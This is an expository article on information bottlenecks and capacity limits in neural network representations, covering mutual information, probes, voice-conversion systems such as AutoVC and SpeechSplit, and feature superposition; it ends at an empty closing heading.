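# Capacity limits and information bottlenecks for controlling what learned representations encode

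## What it means to limit what a representation encodes

A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of intermediate lists of numbers, called internal representations. A representation encodes a property of the input, such as the position of an object in a picture or the identity of a speaker in a recording, to the extent that someone could infer that property from the representation alone. Researchers often want to control which properties a representation encodes. One general approach is to limit how much information it can hold, by using fewer numbers, adding noise to them, rounding them, or restricting how much information passes between parts of the network. The network then has to discard some information about the input. The training objective largely determines what it discards and whether it encodes the remaining information in separate parts of the representation.

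Most methods of this kind developed around the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, computes a code Z from the input X, and its second half, the decoder, rebuilds X from Z. The training loss, called a reconstruction objective, penalizes the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. A code with unlimited capacity could copy the input, so designers place a bottleneck in the middle, a point of restricted capacity that all information on the path must cross. Other networks have the same structure but use the code to help predict a different target Y, which is a label for a classifier, the next token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model, and a score for a reward model.

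### Entropy and mutual information

To speak of "how much" a code holds, one needs a unit. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about a variable before seeing it, roughly as the average number of well-chosen yes/no questions it takes to pin the value down:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guesser is usually right anyway. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from seeing another:

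I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. When X is the input and Z is the code, I(X;Z) is the rate of the code. The rate is zero exactly when X and Z are independent.

Processing cannot create information, so a code computed from X never holds more information about the target than X did. Any one-to-one relabeling of the code also leaves its mutual information with everything else unchanged. Mutual information therefore doesn't depend on the code's format. This makes it general but, as the example below shows, rather unhelpful for telling tidy codes from scrambled ones.

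### The information bottleneck problem

In rate-distortion theory, information theory's account of lossy compression, an engineer chooses a distortion measure and then looks for the lowest rate that keeps distortion tolerable. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that the choice of measure implicitly decides which features survive, and that nobody knows the right measure for something like speech. They proposed instead to define relevant information as information about a second variable. For the same recording, the words are relevant if that variable is the transcript, and the voice is relevant if it is the speaker's identity.

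The problem is then to find a code that keeps I(Z;Y) high and I(X;Z) low. Tishby and colleagues wrote it as the minimization of

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

over all ways, possibly random, of assigning codes to inputs. The number β sets the price. At β = 0 the best code maps every input to a single point, and as β grows the code becomes arbitrarily detailed. (Many later papers attach β to the rate term, so that a large β means strong compression. The reader has to check each time.) Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, give an equivalent statement that is perhaps easier to picture: among all codes with at least a chosen amount of information about Y, find the one with the lowest rate. For small discrete problems with known probabilities an iterative algorithm finds solutions. Neural networks need approximations, usually a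 variational bound that training can optimize in place of the true quantities.

When the target is the input itself (Y = X), the two terms of the information bottleneck objective are the same quantity, so the objective doesn't favor keeping any bit over another. In an autoencoder, the reconstruction loss determines which information is favored. Squared error over pixels, for instance, favors features that change many pixels by a lot. Moving a bottleneck from an autoencoder to a classifier therefore changes the criterion for which features are kept, even if the bottleneck stays identical.

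Two terms describe the ideal outcome. In the definitions that Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use, a code is sufficient for Y if it has lost nothing about the target, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is minimal if no other sufficient code has a lower rate. They also define a nuisance N as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the target, and prove that for a sufficient code

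I(Z;N) ≤ I(X;Z) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the surplus, the rate of the code beyond what the target requires. The code cannot carry more information about nuisances than this. The inequality is the best formal reason to expect that limiting a code's rate will remove nuisance information, but it holds only while the code stays sufficient for the target. Once the limit falls below what the target needs, the code loses relevant information.

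### Three bits, worked through

Let the input X be three independent fair bits, a, b and c. The eight possible inputs are equally likely, so the entropy H(X) is 3 bits. The bit "a xor b" is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Target | What the decoder already has | A smallest sufficient code | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, c), reconstruction | nothing | (a, b, c) | 3 bits |
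| (a, b, c), reconstruction | a | (b, c) | 2 bits |
| a | nothing | a | 1 bit |
| a xor b | nothing | a xor b | 1 bit |
| (a, b) | nothing | (a, b), or (a xor b, b) | 2 bits |

In all these cases the input determines the target. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the smallest sufficient code then carries exactly H(Y) bits, and that a copy of the target or any one-to-one relabeling of it achieves this. This result settles every row except the second.

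In the second row, the decoder receives a separately, as side information. The remaining uncertainty is H(X|a) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits, so the code must supply 2 bits, plus any information it carries about a. A 2-bit code therefore holds no information about a on its own. A designer can use this by giving the decoder a property and limiting the rate, so that the code doesn't use capacity on that property. The code (b, c) works, but so does (a xor b, c), because a decoder that knows a can undo the xor. This second code also holds no information about a on its own, but anyone who later learns b can recover a from it, which is impossible with (b, c).

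When a is the target, b and c are nuisances, and the smallest sufficient code drops both. The larger code (a, b) is also sufficient, but it carries 1 bit more than the target requires. That extra bit is entirely information about b, so Achille and Soatto's bound is tight here.

When the target is a xor b, the network must use both a and b to compute it, yet the 1-bit code reveals neither on its own. If the code is 0, a and b are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1, so seeing the code doesn't help an observer guess a. By the formal definition, a and b are each a nuisance for this target, although together they determine it. Whether the code "contains" a depends on what else the observer knows, since it gives a full bit about a to someone who knows b and no information about a to someone who doesn't.

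The last row shows that compression does not guarantee that features end up in separate places. Both (a, b) and (a xor b, b) take four values with equal probability, have a rate of 2 bits, and determine the target. In (a, b), each digit carries one factor, that is, one of the independent properties that generate the data. In (a xor b, b), the first digit is independent of each factor taken separately. There are 24 ways to label the four combinations with two binary digits, and only 8 of them give each digit a different factor. A method that picked among these labelings at random would fail to separate the factors two times in three.

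Achille and Soatto define a disentangled code as one whose digits are statistically independent. Adding this requirement does not help here, because a xor b and b are also independent of each other.

A tighter limit does not determine which information the code keeps either. Suppose the target is still (a, b) and the designer allows 1 bit. The code could be a, b, or a xor b, or it could transmit the whole pair half the time and a blank otherwise. Each of these codes has a rate of 1 bit and carries 1 bit about the target, so the information bottleneck objective scores them equally. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove more generally that when the input determines the target, codes that copy the target with some probability and otherwise output a constant are optimal at every rate up to the target's entropy, H(Y). They call these solutions uninteresting and conclude that a code can be optimal in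 this sense without being useful. In many classification problems, the input nearly determines the target, because each training image usually has one label.

### Width is not rate

The easiest limit to impose is on the width of a code, its number of dimensions. MIT's *Autoencoders*, a chapter of lecture notes, moves in one sentence from "compressed versions" of the data to a "lower-dimensional" representation. Compression and lower dimension often occur together, but a code can have either without the other. The three bits of the example can be written after a binary point as the single number 0.abc, which equals a/2 + b/4 + c/8. This code has a width of 1 and a rate of 3 bits. The code that repeats the bit a 1,000 times has a width of 1,000 and a rate of 1 bit.

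A noiseless code of width 1 has no finite limit on its rate, because a real number has infinitely many digits. In *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, Boué (2019) stores an entire dataset in one real number by writing each value in binary and stringing the digits together. The decoder doubles the number and discards the whole part, which shifts every binary digit one place to the left, and repeats this until the wanted value comes first. Storing a thousand values at 8 bits each takes a number with about 2,400 decimal digits. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that in ordinary noiseless networks with common smooth activation functions, I(X;Z) is either infinite or equal to H(X), whatever the weights. Researchers dispute what published measurements of I(X;Z) in trained networks measured.

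Narrow codes lose information in practice because the encoder has to learn to pack the data into a few numbers and the decoder has to learn to unpack them, and gradient training does not readily find anything like Boué's scheme. A linear decoder cannot unpack at all, because from k numbers it can only produce outputs in a k-dimensional subspace, however precise the numbers are. The textbook chapter *Autoencoders* notes that with a linear decoder and squared error, the network finds the same subspace as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. It also notes that a powerful enough nonlinear encoder could in theory represent every training example with a one-dimensional code.

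Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text a language model can recover from one vector. They froze the model's weights and, for each text separately, adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced the text from it. Llama-3.2-1B's input vectors have 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each, so each can hold at most 32,768 bits. The model reproduced 512 tokens of book text, and the vector contributed about 2,120 bits, some 6 percent of the maximum. Models of around a billion parameters with the same maximum reproduced between 128 and 512 tokens. The larger Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of book text but only 792 tokens of random words, although the vector contributed a similar number of bits in both cases, roughly 4,870 and 4,540. A language model can predict much of ordinary prose unaided, so its own knowledge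 serves as side information and the vector supplies the rest.

The 1,568 figure needs a modest correction. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as stored if the model reproduced it with 99 percent accuracy when given the correct preceding tokens at each step. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let Llama-3.1-8B generate on its own from such vectors, and average accuracy at that length fell to about 40 percent, because one early mistake leads to errors in the rest of the text. When they required perfect reproduction and lengthened the text one token at a time, they could store 1,438 tokens on average. They also tested models with only the first few layers kept, and found that capacity rose with the number of layers. This is fairly direct evidence that the model reading the vector sets the practical limit, well before the vector itself is full.

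Rounding and noise, by contrast, limit the rate whatever the encoder and decoder learn. A number rounded to τ bits takes at most 2^τ values, so k such numbers carry at most kτ bits. Noise prevents the decoder from telling nearby values apart. If a code number and the noise added to it are both Gaussian (bell-shaped) with variances S and N, the number carries ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits about its noiseless value. Carrying 3 bits therefore requires a signal variance 63 times that of the noise. Because an encoder can raise the rate by scaling up its outputs, noise caps the rate only if something also limits their scale. Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend noisy or rounded codes wherever the input and code are both continuous, so that the rate is finite.

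### Probes

We can compute exactly what each code contains in the three-bit example, but nobody can do this for a real network. Instead, researchers usually train a small model, called a probe, to predict a property from the representation while keeping the network fixed. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the representation encodes the property in a form the probe can use.

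If the probe does badly, we can conclude much less, because the code may still determine the attribute. For example, the code (a xor b, b) determines a completely, but a linear probe for a, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the two digits, gets at most three of the four cases right. A probe with one hidden layer can get all four. Similarly, with the packed number 0.abc, a single threshold at one half recovers a perfectly, but the best single threshold for c is right in only five of the eight cases, because c flips each time the number moves up to its next value.

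A probe gives only a lower bound on the information that a representation Z contains about a property Y. The average cross-entropy, in bits, of any model that predicts Y from Z is at least H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. Kolchinsky and colleagues use this inequality for classifiers. The bound is the entropy of Y minus the probe's expected loss, and it can be far below the true value if the probe is weak. This gap is a particular concern with bottlenecks because a narrow code pushes the encoder to pack information more tightly. If a probe's accuracy falls after narrowing, the property may be gone, or it may be encoded in a form the probe cannot decode.

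## Narrowing the number of dimensions: separating speaker from speech content

Voice conversion changes a recording so that a different person seems to speak the same words. A system that does this well needs a code that holds the words without the voice, so the task is a good test of whether narrowing a code can separate one feature from another. Researchers can also check the separation without a probe, by combining the code with another person's voice and listening to the result. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built such a system, AutoVC, from an autoencoder with a narrow code in the middle. The system learns by reconstructing its own input, so it needs neither transcripts nor recordings of two people reading the same sentences.

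### How AutoVC works

AutoVC uses three networks to process the spectrogram of a recording. The spectrogram divides the recording into 62.5 frames per second and gives the energy in 80 frequency bands for each frame.

The speaker encoder turns a recording into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that describes the voice. Qian and colleagues trained this network beforehand on 3,549 speakers and then left it unchanged. The training loss pulled together the embeddings of one person's recordings and pushed apart those of different people.

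The content encoder computes the code from the spectrogram, with the speaker embedding attached to every frame. Convolutional layers combine neighboring frames, and recurrent layers then read the sequence forward and backward, producing 32 numbers per frame in each direction. The encoder keeps only one output in every 32 in each direction. That leaves 64 numbers for every 32 frames, or 2 numbers for each 80-number frame.

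The decoder copies each piece of the code 32 times to restore the original frame rate, attaches the speaker embedding to every frame, and produces a spectrogram. A separate network turns the spectrogram into sound.

During training, the decoder gets the embedding of the person who is actually speaking. The loss, averaged over the training data, is

L = ‖X̂ − X‖² + μ‖X̃ − X‖² + λ‖E(X̂) − Z‖₁

Here X is the input spectrogram, X̂ is the decoder's final output, and X̃ is a first draft that the decoder's last layers refine. The third term, the content loss, penalizes any difference between the original code Z and the code that the content encoder E produces from the rebuilt speech. Qian and colleagues set both weights, μ and λ, to 1. To convert a voice, they kept the code and swapped in another person's embedding, which they could compute from 20 seconds of speech.

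### Why the right width removes the speaker

The speaker embedding is side information. In the three-bit example, a decoder that already had bit *a* needed only *b* and *c* from the code. Here *a* corresponds to the voice, and *b* and *c* to everything else in the recording.

A very wide code can copy the whole spectrogram, including the voice. The decoder can then ignore the speaker embedding, so swapping in another speaker's embedding doesn't change the output. As the code gets narrower, the encoder has to drop something. It can drop the voice without raising the reconstruction error, because the decoder can get the voice from the embedding, but it can't do the same with the words. At the right width, the code has room for everything except the voice. If it is narrower still, it loses some of the words too, and reconstruction gets worse.

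The right capacity for the bottleneck is H(X|S), the information in the speech X that remains once the speaker embedding S is known, so it depends on what the embedding contains. "Content" in AutoVC therefore means whatever the embedding doesn't supply, which includes rhythm and much of the intonation as well as the words.

### What the measurements show

Qian and colleagues compared AutoVC with a narrower and a wider variant. They measured reconstruction error and trained a probe with three hidden layers to identify the speaker from the code. With 40 speakers, random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

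| | Narrow | AutoVC | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers kept at each sampled step | 32 | 64 | 512 |
| Frames per step | 128 | 32 | 8 |
| Code numbers per 80-number frame | 0.25 | 2 | 64 |
| Reconstruction error | 34.6 | 8.59 | 3.85 |
| Speaker-probe accuracy | 7.5% | 12.0% | 70.5% |

The results match the prediction. Narrowing the code from wide to normal removes most of the speaker information that the probe can detect and moderately worsens reconstruction. Narrowing it further removes little more and quadruples the error. Qian and colleagues describe AutoVC's error as almost as low as the wide model's, which understates the difference, since AutoVC's error is more than twice as large.

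AutoVC's code still contains some information about the speaker, since 12 percent accuracy is almost five times chance. If these accuracies carried over to new recordings, Fano's inequality, a standard bound that converts accuracy into information, would put at least 0.14 bits about the speaker in AutoVC's code and at least 2.9 bits in the wide one. Identifying one of 40 equally common speakers takes 5.3 bits.

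It is unclear whether these results would carry over to new recordings, because Qian and colleagues scored the probe on the same data they trained it on. Nearly every recording has a slightly different code, so a large probe trained for long enough could memorize which speaker produced each one. Memorization would make AutoVC look worse than it is, while a poorly trained probe would make it look better.

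Kwon, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in Your Voice*, later retrained AutoVC and tested a speaker classifier on held-out recordings of 99 speakers from the training set. The classifier identified the speaker 3.7 percent of the time from AutoVC's code and 95.5 percent of the time from the original speech, where chance is about 1 percent. So a small amount of speaker information remains in the code for new recordings, at least for speakers from the training set. They also report that AutoVC often loses content, which they attribute to keeping frames at fixed intervals regardless of what is in them. Their own version uses attention to gather information from nearby frames, then takes the largest value in each interval. With an added loss on converted speech, it reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.1 percent.

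The wide variant is a less clean comparison than the table suggests. Qian and colleagues made the code 32 times larger, but they also set λ to 0 for this model, which removes the content loss. The jump from 12.0 to 70.5 percent therefore reflects both changes, and the experiment doesn't show how much is due to width.

### Comparison with adversarial removal

The main alternative at the time was to train the encoder directly to remove speaker information. In *Multi-target Voice Conversion without Parallel Data by Adversarially Learning Disentangled Audio Representations*, Chou, Yeh and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to recognize the speaker from the code while training the encoder to make that classifier fail. They then trained a new classifier of the same design on the finished code. Its accuracy on 20 speakers was 45.1 percent, down from 91.6 percent without the adversarial training.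 An encoder can evidently learn to make one classifier fail while leaving speaker information that another can use.

AutoVC's probe reached 14.2 percent accuracy on the same 20 speakers, where chance is 5 percent. Qian and colleagues conclude that tuning the code's width removes speaker information more effectively than adversarial training does. The figures don't quite support this, because the two probes had different designs and Chou and colleagues' adversarially trained code was some 32 times wider than AutoVC's narrow code. Chou and colleagues' encoder outputs 512 numbers for every 8 frames, or roughly 64 per frame, which is the size of AutoVC's wide variant. Neither group tried adversarial training on a code as narrow as AutoVC's, or tested both codes with the same probe.

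Listeners rated AutoVC's naturalness above 3 out of 5 for every combination of male and female speakers, while the two competing systems, including Chou and colleagues', almost always scored below 3. Natural speech scores about 4.5. But AutoVC generated sound with WaveNet, a neural network, while Chou and colleagues used Griffin-Lim, an older signal-processing method that tends to sound worse, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the code either.

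### The theorem and its limits

Qian and colleagues support AutoVC with a theorem, which rests on several assumptions:

- All recordings of one person have the same speaker embedding, and different people have different ones.
- Every speaker's speech carries the same amount of information.
- Speech takes finitely many values and is a stationary, ergodic Markov process. Roughly, its statistics stay the same over time, and each frame depends only on a fixed number of earlier frames.
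- The code for a recording of T frames has a width of n = ⌊n\* + T^(2/3)⌋, where n\* is the length of the best lossless code for the speech once the speaker is known.

By the theorem, there is an encoder and a decoder for each T such that, as T grows, the loss goes to zero and the distribution of converted speech approaches that of the target speaker saying the same thing, as measured by the divergence per frame. The slack of T^(2/3) becomes negligible relative to the length of the recording.

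This claim is only that a good solution exists. Gradient training might not find it, and bad solutions can have an equally low loss. One bad solution is the code (a xor b, c) from the three-bit example, where a is the voice and b and c are the words. It is as small as (b, c) and allows equally good reconstruction. But if the decoder receives the other voice, it undoes the xor with the wrong value and flips b, so the output has the new voice but the wrong words.

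The published proof does not address this case. It shows that the code is nearly independent of the speaker overall, but its last step requires the code to be independent of the speaker for any given content, which is a stronger condition. The mixed code satisfies only the weaker one. AutoVC probably avoids such codes because it is easier for a network to encode a vowel in a similar way for all speakers than to scramble it differently for each. If so, the separation is due to the network and its training, since the capacity limit allows both codes.

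The proof also assigns each number in the code a finite capacity, which a noiseless number doesn't have. Qian and colleagues argue in a closing note that the content loss softly restricts the range of each number, and that without this loss the capacity can be unbounded and the theorem doesn't apply. By this account, the theorem doesn't cover their own wide variant. But a noiseless number has infinite capacity even when its range is restricted.

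### Pitch leaks through

The recipe removes only what the decoder receives by another route, and AutoVC's speaker embedding turned out to lack important information about pitch. *F0-Consistent Many-to-Many Non-Parallel Voice Conversion via Conditional Autoencoder* (Qian, Jin and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with the same lead author, reports that the pitch of AutoVC's output jumps between the source speaker's and the target's. When men's voices were converted to women's or the reverse, the distribution of pitch in the output had two peaks, one for each gender.

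They suggest that the embedding describes a speaker's typical intonation too poorly for the decoder to rebuild it, so training pushes the encoder to put pitch into the code. During conversion, this pitch conflicts with the new speaker's embedding.

To fix this, they also gave the decoder the pitch of every frame, adjusted for each speaker's average and spread so that it carried the melody of the sentence but not the speaker's range. The code stayed at 2 numbers per frame. To test whether pitch had left the code, they froze the encoder and trained a new decoder on only the code and the speaker embedding. Its output had a plausible pitch range for the target speaker but a random melody, so the code held little of the original melody. This test is more demanding than a speaker probe because it trains a full decoder to recover the feature.

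Listeners preferred the new system to AutoVC in 93 percent of comparisons for male-to-female conversion, 83 percent for female-to-male, and 52 percent for conversion between two women. This pattern would fit an improvement that came from pitch, since two women's pitch ranges are often close.

### Three bottlenecks at once: SpeechSplit

AutoVC needs a label or an embedding for the feature it removes, but rhythm labels are unavailable without transcripts. In *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to separate rhythm, pitch and content without such labels. Their system, SpeechSplit, has three encoders with codes of different widths, and each code acts as side information for the others. As in AutoVC, the decoder also receives the speaker's identity, which supplies the timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice.

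The rhythm encoder gets the intact spectrogram. The content encoder gets a version in which random stretches of 19 to 32 frames have been sped up or slowed down, and the pitch encoder gets the pitch contour with the same distortion. Only the rhythm encoder has access to the full timing, so its code has to carry that timing, and the code is too narrow to hold anything else. Content must then go through the content encoder, because the pitch contour doesn't contain it, and pitch is left for the pitch encoder.

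The rhythm, content and pitch codes have widths of 1, 8 and 32 in each direction of reading, and the system samples them every 8 frames. Counting both directions, that is 0.25, 2 and 8 numbers per frame. The content code is as large as AutoVC's, although AutoVC's code also has to carry rhythm and pitch.

Qian and colleagues tested SpeechSplit by replacing one encoder's input with another person's recording of the same sentence. Listeners then judged which of the two original recordings the result resembled in rhythm, pitch and timbre. Each replacement changed mostly the intended aspect. When they widened the rhythm code, replacing the rhythm input changed all three aspects and the other replacements changed nothing, because all the information had moved into the rhythm code. This experiment is better evidence for the role of capacity than AutoVC's table because it shows where the information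 went.

This system also has a theorem, which assumes that the four components are independent and that each code has exactly the entropy of the component it should carry. Qian and colleagues call these conditions relatively stringent and say they may not hold in practice. Even when they do hold, a code that combines content with the speaker by xor has the right entropy and allows perfect reconstruction, so achieving the lowest loss doesn't guarantee separation.

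The rhythm code, too, may contain more than rhythm. When Qian and colleagues replaced it with a simple measure of loudness over time, the syllables came at the right times but had the wrong sounds. They infer that the rhythm code must also carry some cue about which piece of content belongs in which slot.

### Avoiding the tuning

Choosing the widths is, in Qian and colleagues' words, "the most difficult part of getting SPEECHSPLIT to work properly". Their guide tells the designer to set one code to zero and check what is missing from the output. If the speech is still clear without the rhythm code, that code is too narrow. If the output keeps the original vowel sounds without the content code, the content code is too narrow and the rhythm code too wide. If changing the speaker doesn't change the voice, the rhythm or content code is too wide. These tests require the designer to know in advance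 which features the codes should hold and to recognize them in the output.

In *SPEECHSPLIT2.0*, Chan, Qian and colleagues (2022) point out that the widths also need retuning for each new dataset. Their version removes unwanted information before it reaches the encoders. For the content encoder, they flatten the recording's pitch to its average, shift its resonances by a random factor to disguise the voice, and distort the timing as before. The rhythm encoder gets only a heavily smoothed outline of the spectrum, which shows where syllables begin and end but little of what they contain.

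They trained both systems with the tuned widths and with much wider codes, 64 numbers per frame for every encoder. The wide version of the original SpeechSplit failed as expected, with everything passing through the rhythm code. SpeechSplit 2.0 converted the intended aspect at either width. But it did so at a price in intelligibility, which Chan and colleagues measured as the percentage of characters that a speech recognizer got wrong:

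| | Pitch conversion | Rhythm conversion | Timbre conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechSplit, tuned widths | 30.8% | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| SpeechSplit 2.0, same widths | 54.4% | 62.6% | 43.5% |
| SpeechSplit 2.0, wide codes | 37.8% | 54.5% | 39.2% |

They attribute the extra errors to processing artifacts, mainly mistakes in detecting pitch. Within SpeechSplit 2.0, wider codes produce more intelligible speech in every column. Once the input no longer contains the unwanted features, a narrow code has less to remove and mainly loses content.

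Another approach keeps the bottleneck but makes its width adjustable. In *VaSAB*, Bous and Roebel (2023) changed the pitch of a voice using an autoencoder whose decoder receives the desired pitch as side information. Earlier work had found that the code needed 8 numbers per step for speech but only 3 for singing, so no fixed width suited both. Bous and Roebel used a code of 64 numbers and applied dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, at a rate that could differ for each type of recording. Dropping a fraction r leaves an effective width of (1 − r) times the full width, so an effective width of 3 out of 64 means dropping about 95 percent.

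At that rate the decoder would almost never receive a complete code in training and couldn't learn to use one. Bous and Roebel therefore either passed the whole code or erased all of it for a tenth of the training examples. When lowering singing by 16 semitones, their model trained on both speech and singing scored 3.00 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.00 for the fixed bottleneck. When raising singing by 8 semitones, it scored 3.65, compared with 2.53. For speech the differences were smaller and mostly within the margin of error. The method still needs tuning, since Bous and Roebel took the values 3 and 8 from earlier experiments, but one trained model can now handle both speech and singing.

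### Bottlenecks in recent voice conversion

Bous and Roebel observed in 2023 that bottlenecks had lost popularity because they tend to remove more than the intended attribute. Bottlenecks have survived in newer systems, mostly as vector quantization. Instead of using few dimensions, these systems replace each vector in the code with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. A codebook with K entries allows at most log₂ K bits per vector, so it limits the rate directly, as rounding does.

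*Vevo* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) controls what is filtered out by varying the size of the codebook. It starts from the features of HuBERT, a speech model trained without labels, which contain timbre, speaking style and words (*Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)*, 2025). A first codebook filters out the timbre, and a smaller one also filters out much of the style, leaving mainly the words. *TVTSyn* (2026), a real-time voice conversion system, is closer still to AutoVC. Its decoder reconstructs speech from a content code and a speaker embedding, with a quantized bottleneck to remove remaining speaker information. *Universal Speech Content Factorization* (Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still uses dimension reduction. It extracts a low-dimensional content representation with a linear map and reports that this suppresses timbre while preserving the sounds of speech.

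Other recent systems avoid the bottleneck. *Zero-VC* (2026) contrasts its method with "traditional lossy information bottlenecks". During training, it disguises the speaker in each recording before encoding it, much as SpeechSplit 2.0 cleans its inputs. *MimicLM* (2026) lists AutoVC and Vevo among current approaches but considers complete separation difficult. It uses synthetic speech to create pairs of recordings with the same words in different voices, so a model can learn conversion directly from examples.

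Quantizing a code doesn't always remove speaker information. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) finds that some streams of speech tokens retain it and recommends testing content codes for it instead of assuming it is gone. The paper also finds that a classifier's accuracy at identifying the speaker is not the same as how similar two voices sound to a listener, so a low probe score like AutoVC's doesn't by itself show that listeners would no longer hear the original voice.

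## How features share too few dimensions

AutoVC's encoder could drop information about the speaker's voice with little loss because the decoder received it separately. Most layers have no such side information. The input often has far more features that help predict the target than the layer has dimensions, and narrowing the layer widens this gap. A network can ignore a feature, give it its own dimension, or store it in a direction that overlaps with those of other features, which researchers call superposition. With superposition, a narrower layer may hold the same features, only more mixed together.

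### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a small autoencoder that shows all three outcomes. Its input X is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The encoder multiplies the list by a matrix W to get a code of m numbers, fewer than n, and the decoder applies the same matrix in reverse:

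Z = WX

X̂ = ReLU(WᵀZ + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Column i of the matrix, Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the code. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with each feature weighted by an importance that the experimenter sets.

With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

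### Why rare features can share a dimension

Suppose two features are each 0 or 1, are independently present with probability p, and have to fit into one number. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, compare two codes for this case. One stores the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. The other is

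Z = x₁ − x₂

The decoder reads a positive code as the first feature, a negative code as the second, and zero as neither. It fails only when both are present and cancel out, so its expected error is 2p². If each feature is present 5 percent of the time, the error is 0.05 for the first code and 0.005 for the shared one. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. (If the decoder outputs the ignored feature's average instead of 0, the threshold falls to one third.)

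Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with value t, the decoder's readings before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU removes the two negative readings, so recovery is exact. If two features are active with value t, the decoder recovers each as t/2. If all three are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

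Interference is the part of a feature's reading that comes from other active features. Interference is lower when features are rare, because they are rarely active at the same time. The ReLU also helps by removing negative interference on absent features. With a linear decoder, even a single active feature causes errors on the features that overlap it.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

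Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

A feature's capacity is the squared overlap of its vector with itself, divided by the sum of that vector's squared overlaps with all the vectors, its own included. Capacity is 1 if no other vector overlaps the feature's, and is defined as 0 if the feature has no vector. The capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the width of the layer.

If two features have vectors of length 1 that point in opposite directions along one dimension, each vector's overlap is 1 with itself and −1 with the other, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. If three features have vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other in a plane, each vector overlaps the other two by −1/2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In both cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions, which is 1 for the two features and 2 for the three.

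This kind of capacity measures fractions of a dimension, not bits, so it doesn't give the rate of the code. It doesn't show whether a decoder can recover the feature, either. Two vectors pointing in the same direction also get 1/2 each, but a decoder can't tell from their code, x₁ + x₂, which of the two features is present.

### Which features get a dimension

Scherlis and colleagues treat the width as a fixed amount of capacity that training divides among the features. A feature's marginal loss reduction is the amount by which the loss falls when that feature gets slightly more capacity. At the optimum, this amount has the same value, λ, for every feature that has part of a dimension, because otherwise moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal loss reduction is below λ even when it has none, and it gets a full dimension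 if its marginal loss reduction is still above λ as it reaches one.

Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. If returns increase, adding capacity to a partly represented feature is better than starting another, so each feature gets full capacity or none.

They solved this exactly for a network that predicts a single number, the sum of the squared features weighted by importances vᵢ. Here the target is not the input, so the result doesn't depend on a reconstruction objective. Returns diminish when the features' kurtosis k, which is high when most of the variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3. For features that are active a fraction p of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, k is 1.8/p. Sharing can therefore be optimal once features are active less than 60 percent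 of the time. The capacities are then

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The value of λ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the width. For four features with importances 4, 3, 2 and 1, the formula gives these capacities:

| Width | Features active 10% of the time | Features always active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
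| 3 | 1, 1, 0.71, 0.29 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0.88, 0.63, 0.37, 0.12 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.17, 0.02 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

When the features are always active, each reduction in width removes the least important remaining feature and leaves the others free of interference. When the features are rarely active, no reduction removes any of them completely, but going from 3 dimensions to 2 makes the two most important features lose their dedicated dimensions.

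The exact numbers are specific to this model, but Scherlis and colleagues found the same general pattern in networks with other activation functions and in networks like Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder. Common features switched sharply between getting no dimension and getting a full one, while rare features shared dimensions over a range of importances.

### What narrowing does to a code

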